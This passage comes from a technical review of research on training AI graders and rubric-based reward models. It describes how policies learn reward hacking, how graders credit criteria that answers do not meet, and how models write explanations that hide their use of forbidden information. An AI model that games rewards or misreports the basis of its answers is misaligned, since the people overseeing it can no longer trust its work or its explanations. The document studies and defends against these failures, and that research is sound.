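Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a strict check could reject valid alternative reasons. They think this is rare, because strong models from different companies tend to agree with the references. But models can also agree because they share habits, as the judges of the Thai bar essays may have done.

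The results also depend on how many reasons a grader has to find, because a critique can identify the decisive fault in an answer and still miss lesser ones. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 5.6% of the time on HelpSteer3 in this test, but no model in the Qwen study recovered much more than 40% of the human reasons from the same dataset.

### Learning from a small number of human critiques

Both methods need reference reasons for every training pair, and human critiques are expensive. EnGRICH, from October 2026, needs reference reasons for only some pairs. Li and colleagues used 60,000 pairs; 12,000 had human critiques, and the rest had only labels showing which answer was better.

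Two additional models help during training. One reads a pair of answers and lists up to five points that a good critique should cover. It learns to do this from the human critiques, which a stronger model has converted into lists. The other compares the grader's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

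$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three of five points and omits the other two gets a score of 6/8, or 0.75. If it omits one and gets the other wrong, it gets 6/9, or 0.67, so an incorrect claim lowers the score more than an omission.

A wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct one earns $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count. EnGRICH is therefore more lenient than the other methods when a grader is right for the wrong reasons:

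| Training | Correct verdict, all reasons match | Correct verdict, no reasons match | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R-Align | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EnGRICH | $1 + \lambda$ | 1 | 0 |

When every critique in a group ends in a wrong verdict, the rewards tie and the grader learns nothing. EnGRICH then gives the grader one of these critiques, along with the list of points and their marks, and asks it to try again. The prompt doesn't reveal the correct verdict. If the new critique reaches that verdict, it replaces the original critique, so the rewards no longer tie.

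The model that lists the points keeps learning from the 48,000 pairs without critiques. It gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its list than critiques with wrong ones. This partly brings back the original problem, because a point can help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones without being a good reason. The 12,000 human critiques limit this problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with human judgment on new kinds of data.

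They trained two graders and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The Qwen team's gains do not appear in the second row, mainly because their method needs a critique for every pair. It could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while verdict-only training used all 60,000.

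The reward for reasons also improved the critiques. Judged by GPT-5.5 against human critiques, Gemma3-12B's were unreliable for 17.1% of correct verdicts, compared with 25.8% without the reward. Even with the reward, their agreement with human critiques was only 19.4 out of 100.

A policy trained with the EnGRICH grader scored 87.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, up from 84.8% before training. After training with the verdict-only grader instead, the score was 83.7%.

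### Measuring whether an explanation supports its verdict

A developer without reference reasons can still check whether an explanation supports its verdict. Zhao and Daumé do this in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* for models that decide whether hotel and product reviews are genuine or fake. In one example, GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and also why the same review was fake, and both explanations cited its very positive language. A reason that fits either verdict can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

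Their measure, PEX (short for prediction–explanation consistency), is the change in the model's confidence when it reads the explanation. Let $a$ be the verdict, $\neg a$ the opposite verdict, $q$ the question and $e$ the explanation:

$$C = \log\frac{P(a \mid q, e)}{P(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises this to 95%, or 19 to 1, the score is $\log(19/4)$, or 1.56. If the explanation instead lowers it from 80% to 60%, the score is −0.98. Zhao and Daumé count explanations with scores below zero as inconsistent and those with scores above 2 as consistent.

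By this standard, 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral were inconsistent. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. The figures may also exaggerate the problem. An explanation that lowers a model's confidence in the verdict from 99.9% to 99% scores −2.3, although that confidence is still very high. The researchers had also trained the models to classify reviews without explanations, so any additional text in the prompt might have reduced the models' confidence.

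To improve the scores, they had each model write 80 explanations per review and ranked them by PEX. They then used direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred texts more probable and rejected texts less probable without a separate reward model. The preferred explanations came from the top 5% or 10% and the rejected ones from the bottom. Average PEX scores rose in every case:

| | Mistral | Llama-2 | Yi-1.5 |
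|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, before | −5.6 | −3.9 | 1.3 |
| Hotels, after | −0.5 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Products, before | −6.5 | −4.4 | −1.7 |
| Products, after | −3.7 | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading on a scale that includes negative numbers. The 292.3% improvement is a rise from 1.3 to 5.1. Mistral's average stayed below zero for both kinds of reviews.

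An explanation can support a verdict without revealing its cause, so the researchers tested faithfulness separately. They trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 of the original model's verdicts with explanations, then tested how well it predicted the original model's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. Explanations that reveal the basis for the verdicts should make the student's predictions more accurate. Students trained on explanations from the PEX-trained model scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than students trained on the earlier explanations.

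However, the original models were right about 93% of the time, so anything that helped a student recognize fake reviews would also help it predict the models' verdicts. An explanation could improve the student's predictions by teaching it a real sign of a fake review that the original model had never used. Testing the students only on reviews that the original model got wrong would better distinguish learning how that model judges from learning to recognize fake reviews.

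A developer could apply PEX to a grader by measuring how much its critique shifts the probability of "A is better". But training on this measure rewards any critique that convinces the model, even one that makes false claims. The imaginary word-counting grader could do well on this measure, because a list of an answer's merits supports a high score even when the grader based that score on length.

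### What matching reasons leave open

Suppose a grader trained on reasons compares two answers about chest pain. It picks one and writes that the other never urges an emergency call, which is also the reason the experts gave. The missing advice may have decided the verdict, or the grader may have favored the longer answer from the start and then looked for faults in the shorter one. The reward is the same in both cases, because Wang, Lai, Li and their colleagues all score the reasons and the verdict without testing whether one depends on the other. The false-label experiments showed that a date can sway a judge's choice even when the judge gives sensible reasons that never mention it.

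Wang and colleagues also found that when they rewarded only the grader's reasons, it began giving verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both reasons and verdicts discourages such contradictions, but a grader can avoid them by choosing its verdict first and then finding reasons that fit.

Still, training on reasons probably affects the verdicts as well as the writing. To report that an advertisement omits the product's name, a grader has to extract that fact from the text, and it can then use the fact in its verdict. The gains on RM-Bench, which presents each answer in several styles, also suggest that the verdicts depend less on style. But the graders might have become better at checking content without relying on the particular reasons they list.

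A more direct test would be to edit the answers, for example by adding the emergency advice to the losing one. Training on edited answers, as in Crome, rewards a grader for responding to the relevant change itself.

The human lists are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only faults and to drop conflicting comments. In one of their examples, a user claims that a politician admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator praised the better answer for its accurate details about the career of Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. The final list contains three faults in the other answer and no merits, so a grader that gave the annotator's reason would get no credit for it.

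A grader can lose reward for listing a real fault that the experts missed. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the grader lists two of them first, which earns $(1 + 1)/4$, or 0.50. If it puts a real but unlisted fault ahead of them, the matches move to second and third place and the reward drops to $(1/2 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.29. This will happen more often as graders get better at finding faults. Developers could reduce the problem by asking experts to review unmatched reasons and add the valid ones to the list, but that would make the human critiques even more expensive.

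## What survives when a model is trained against the grader

A grader can be right about nearly every ordinary answer and still teach a policy the wrong thing, because training changes the answers the policy writes. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to questions like the chest-pain one. The grader correctly credits 200 of them with urging an emergency call and correctly gives no credit to 780. It also credits the other 20, which sound urgent but don't urge a call. The grader is right 98% of the time, so a developer who compared it with human labels would probably be satisfied.

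Training makes credited answers more common. If the policy ended up writing only credited answers, in the same proportions as before, 20 in every 220 would lack the emergency call, and the grader's error rate would rise from 2% to 9% even though the grader had not changed. The rate would rise further if sounding urgent were easier for the policy to learn than recognizing an emergency. A repeatable grader makes this worse because it rewards the same mistake every time.

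Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this effect to measure it. They treat a grader's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, a bias and random noise. They say reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while average quality stays level or falls. To give a grader a known bias, they added a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, then trained a small policy on the biased score. In six of eight settings, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

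The policies began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. They tended to start sooner when the feature had occurred more often in good answers early in training. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is worrying because such features are hard to detect beforehand. If urgent-sounding answers usually do urge a call, a grader that rewards the tone will agree with human labels until the policy learns to use the tone without urging a call.

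A policy can gain points without improving if the grader wrongly marks a criterion as met. The policy can also meet the criterion but write a worse answer overall. These failures need different tests and remedies.

### Criteria that the grader wrongly marks as met

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both failures in May 2026. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject. The panel's grades did not affect training.

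With GPT-4o-mini, the training grader's ratings rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. To find out how much of the gain was false, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. For each criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $w_{ik}$ be its points. Let $N_{ik}$ be 1 if the grader credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and let $J_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

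$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik} J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik} N_{ik}}$$

If a grader newly credits an emergency call worth five points and a question about symptoms worth two, and the panel rejects only the call, the rate is 5/7, or 71%. The results were:

| Training grader | Medical | Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

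By the end of training, most of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave was for things no panel member found in the answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise on medical questions, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The rate could rise without more false credit, because real gains become rarer once a policy stops improving. But scores on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, also fell. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

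The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because some of the credit the panel rejected may have been correct. On about 3,200 verdicts per subject, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members all scored around 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and scientific experts, compared with about 75 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B was.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly marked as met by type of error. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of what the criterion required. In 34.6%, it treated something the answer left unstated as stated, and in 29.4%, it accepted something related but different. The first type was the most common even though the prompt ruled out partial credit. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions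 for both models.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

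For their test, they took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything the relevant criterion required and left the general remarks in place. In a second version, it deleted general remarks and left the required content. The table shows how often the judges still gave credit:

| Judge | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
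| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Most verdicts stayed the same after the content they were supposed to depend on was deleted. Some of the original answers may never have contained that content, but in that case they should not have received credit in the first place.

Checking a policy with three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to tell when to stop:

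1. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric included in its instructions.
2. The researchers calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it.
3. They subtract the logarithm of the first probability from that of the second, averaged over the length of the answer.

The difference is usually negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's ratings did, whereas GPT-4o-mini's ratings kept rising almost to the end. The measure uses the policy's own probabilities, so it doesn't require a better grader. But it only shows how well the policy has learned the rubric, which may leave out things that matter.

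### Criteria that a worse answer meets

To study such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They became nearly three times as long and included more false claims. The weighting of the grading criteria may explain these changes. When a language model classified 12,956 criteria, those about what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the points, and those about truth or avoiding faults carried only 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the content criteria, up from 27.6%,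 and 49.6% of the others, down slightly from 51.6%.

A rubric writer can list ten things a good answer about chest pain should mention, but not every way to get them wrong. In the ProRubric experiments, adding up many small merits led to medical answers that covered more but were less appropriate.

The comparison without the rubric applied its own standard, though, which put more weight on faults than the rubric did. Its prompt asked the panel to rate conciseness and count false claims, and stated that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. No physicians chose between the answers. Even so, a loss of factual correctness is hard to defend under any standard for medical advice.

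A stronger grader reduced this failure but didn't eliminate it. In the medical comparison, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers found only a correlation between content criteria and worse answers, and they suggest adding criteria for specific faults as a next step.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make shortcuts less reliable. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as being well organized, so a policy can learn one template that earns the same points on every question. At each training step, their method randomly drops 30% or 50% of a question's criteria but always keeps at least three. The grader rates all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the ratings stay comparable.

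Two answers can each lead the group average by four points, one through a single criterion and the other through one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is always four or zero, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second. The researchers suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on one criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established cause.

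They trained Qwen policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check them on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, at its best and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | Medical, best | Medical, late | Scientific, best | Scientific, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
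| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to seven points, and by up to 5.3 among the smaller policies, but every policy in the table still got worse after its peak. On scientific questions, the policy with no criteria left out peaked ten points above the late scores of the policies with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, if the developer could reliably recognize it. Dropout is useful mainly as protection against training for too long.

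Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the answers in a group also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so that no near-duplicate remains to reward the same shortcut. If two criteria test for the same thing and each is removed independently half the time, both are removed 25% of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50%. Block Dropout improved Claude's scores further for both subjects and every policy size.

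Dropout never changes the wording or points of the criteria, and the developer can publish them before training. However, each training rating uses only part of the rubric. When a step leaves out the criterion about the emergency call, the answer that only asks about symptoms and explains causes beats the one that only urges the call. The software derives the random choice of criteria from the question's identifier and the step number, independently of the answers, so a developer could later reconstruct which criteria counted. Dropout can't add a missing criterion, so it offers little protection against faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

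### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can look for missing criteria before the policy has a chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method called RubricArmor that simulates exploitation and repairs the rubric in response:

1. A language model writes a rubric for a question.
2. The model then tries to write a seriously flawed answer that meets every criterion.
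3. A separate call to the model, which doesn't include the rubric, checks whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. If it is, the model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails and a review finds that the other valid criteria are intact.
5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a revision.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer passes until a new criterion covers the location.

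On nine sets of answer pairs, a grader using the repaired rubrics chose the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Having the model write flawed answers to exploit the rubric seems to matter, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible flaws. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 in one test.

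More accurate verdicts don't always produce better policies, so the researchers also trained three policies on 2,000 real user questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that adjusted for length or style. On medical questions, which were not the focus of training, the policies improved on all five measures of quality.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. Unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they didn't track whether the training grader and a stronger grader increasingly disagreed during training. The same model wrote the flawed answers, confirmed the flaws and repaired the criteria, so it could have missed the same problem at every stage.

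RubricArmor makes it easier to hold a grader to its stated grounds because the rubric changes only before training, and the same final text then applies to every answer. A physician could review that text, object to a criterion and know that the policy would learn from the approved version. But the simulated exploits may differ from those the policy discovers over thousands of attempts.

### Revising the rubric while the policy learns

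Other methods adapt to the policy's behavior. A fixed rubric can stop distinguishing between answers as the policy changes, so *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model together with the policy that answers the questions.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, starts with a written rubric and limits how far it can change. It also makes false credit harder to earn by having the judge give three scores for each criterion and counting only the lowest. The scores measure whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the required content, and is supported by the available evidence. An answer about the stent that never asks for the patient's location should score low for content even if the judge thinks it satisfies the criterion.

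Between training stages, a language model rewrites unclear rubric criteria using the policy's answers. A revision takes effect only if it brings verdicts on other answers closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that it preserves the original requirement.

The points change too. If the policy fails a group of criteria at rate $L_g$, and $\bar{L}$ is the average rate for all groups, the adjustment for that group is

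$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta(L_g - \bar{L})$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. Each criterion's original points are then multiplied by $e^{\tau_g}$. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 10% in weight. Limits on the adjustment prevent an optional criterion from overtaking an essential one of the same kind.

On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with fixed answers, three policies trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than policies trained with a static judge and GRPO. The changing rubric contributed less than these gains suggest, because three other training algorithms also beat GRPO, and the best of them came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric.

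MetaRubric changed 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once, even though physicians had written them. This figure includes changes to labels that link related criteria. MetaRubric also changed 29.8% of the criteria for PubMedQA and 60.6% of those for a set of dental X-ray questions.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the final rubric without further revisions. The results for the 4-billion-parameter policies on medical conversations and dental X-rays were:

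| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Static judge with GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final MetaRubric rubric, no further changes | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric with changes during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Training with the final rubric alone recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of MetaRubric's gains, and did worse than ordinary training with a static judge. Fan and Yoon think the sequence of rubric changes matters, because criteria that help late in training may be less useful at the start. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

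If they are right, the final rubric doesn't describe the standard that shaped the policy. Finding out why the policy learned a habit would require every version of the rubric and the dates each applied. The same answer could also get different ratings at different stages. In the paper's illustration, the reward for using evidence drops from 6 points to 5, and the penalty for overstatement grows from 6 to 8. An answer that used evidence but overstated its conclusion would go from 0 to −3.

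Courts also revise their rules, but Simpson and Raz would require a narrowed rule to support earlier decisions. MetaRubric can't require this, because its purpose is to stop giving credit that earlier versions gave by mistake. Its review preserves the original requirement as a language model understands it. Revising the rubric may make the verdicts more accurate, but it weakens the rubric as a commitment made before anyone saw the answers. A policy's answers influence the standard for judging its later ones, and the developer has to trust the review to keep that standard from drifting toward whatever the policy already does. Publishing each revision before it takes effect would restore some of the commitment, but only for the next stage.

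### When the grader rewards invented reasons

Rubrics can require a policy both to answer correctly and to explain how it reached its answer. A grader then has to judge the explanation without knowing whether it is true. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) show in *Truthful or Fabricated?* how this can reward a policy for inventing its reasons.

In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved mathematics problems. Its prompt included worked solutions, sometimes including one for the problem it was solving, and an instruction not to use them. In the other, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was instructed to avoid stereotypes. The researchers could test whether the model had used the forbidden information by removing it and checking whether the answer changed.

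Scalar reward models rated the answers from the text alone. In the mathematics experiment, a correct answer lost points for breaking the instruction if its explanation admitted using the solution, and otherwise kept its high score. This gave a policy that used the solution an incentive to omit that fact from its explanation.

Choosing the highest-rated of 16 answers raised accuracy in mathematics from 74.7% to 93.3%, while admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. The reward model also picked out correct answers when the solution was missing, so the rise in accuracy doesn't prove cheating. The pronoun experiment gives clearer evidence, because the effect of mentioning a profession on stereotyped choices grew from 7.9 to 23.1 percentage points while admissions rose by only 9.7 points.

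The remedy gives the reward model evidence about what influenced the answer. The researchers replace the relevant solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and have the policy answer again. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original explanation saying that the policy used the forbidden information. The reward model then rates the explanation with this sentence included, so the policy no longer gets a higher rating by not mentioning that it used the information.

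Ferreira and colleagues used the ratings to train policies with direct preference optimization. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the policy gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, and didn't admit using it. With the larger reward model, and taking the majority result of 16 answers per question, the shares were:

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
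|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Reward model sees only the text | 39.0% | 26.0% |
| Admission added whenever the answer changed | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Admission added only if the forbidden information favored the original answer | 34.3% | 15.2% |

The added evidence reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in mathematics, where the rate also stayed above its starting point in most cases, even with the added evidence. One reason may be that sampled answers sometimes change by chance, which would make the added admission false. The developer also has to know in advance which information to remove. Because the reward model penalizes any admission, the policy learns to avoid the forbidden information more than it learns to admit using it.

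A developer could use the same kind of evidence to train a grader on its reasons. Suppose the grader's critique says that an answer lost because it didn't urge an emergency call. The developer would reward the grader for that reason only if adding this advice to the answer made the grader less confident in its verdict. Requiring the verdict to reverse would be too strict, because the answer might have other faults that still justify the loss.
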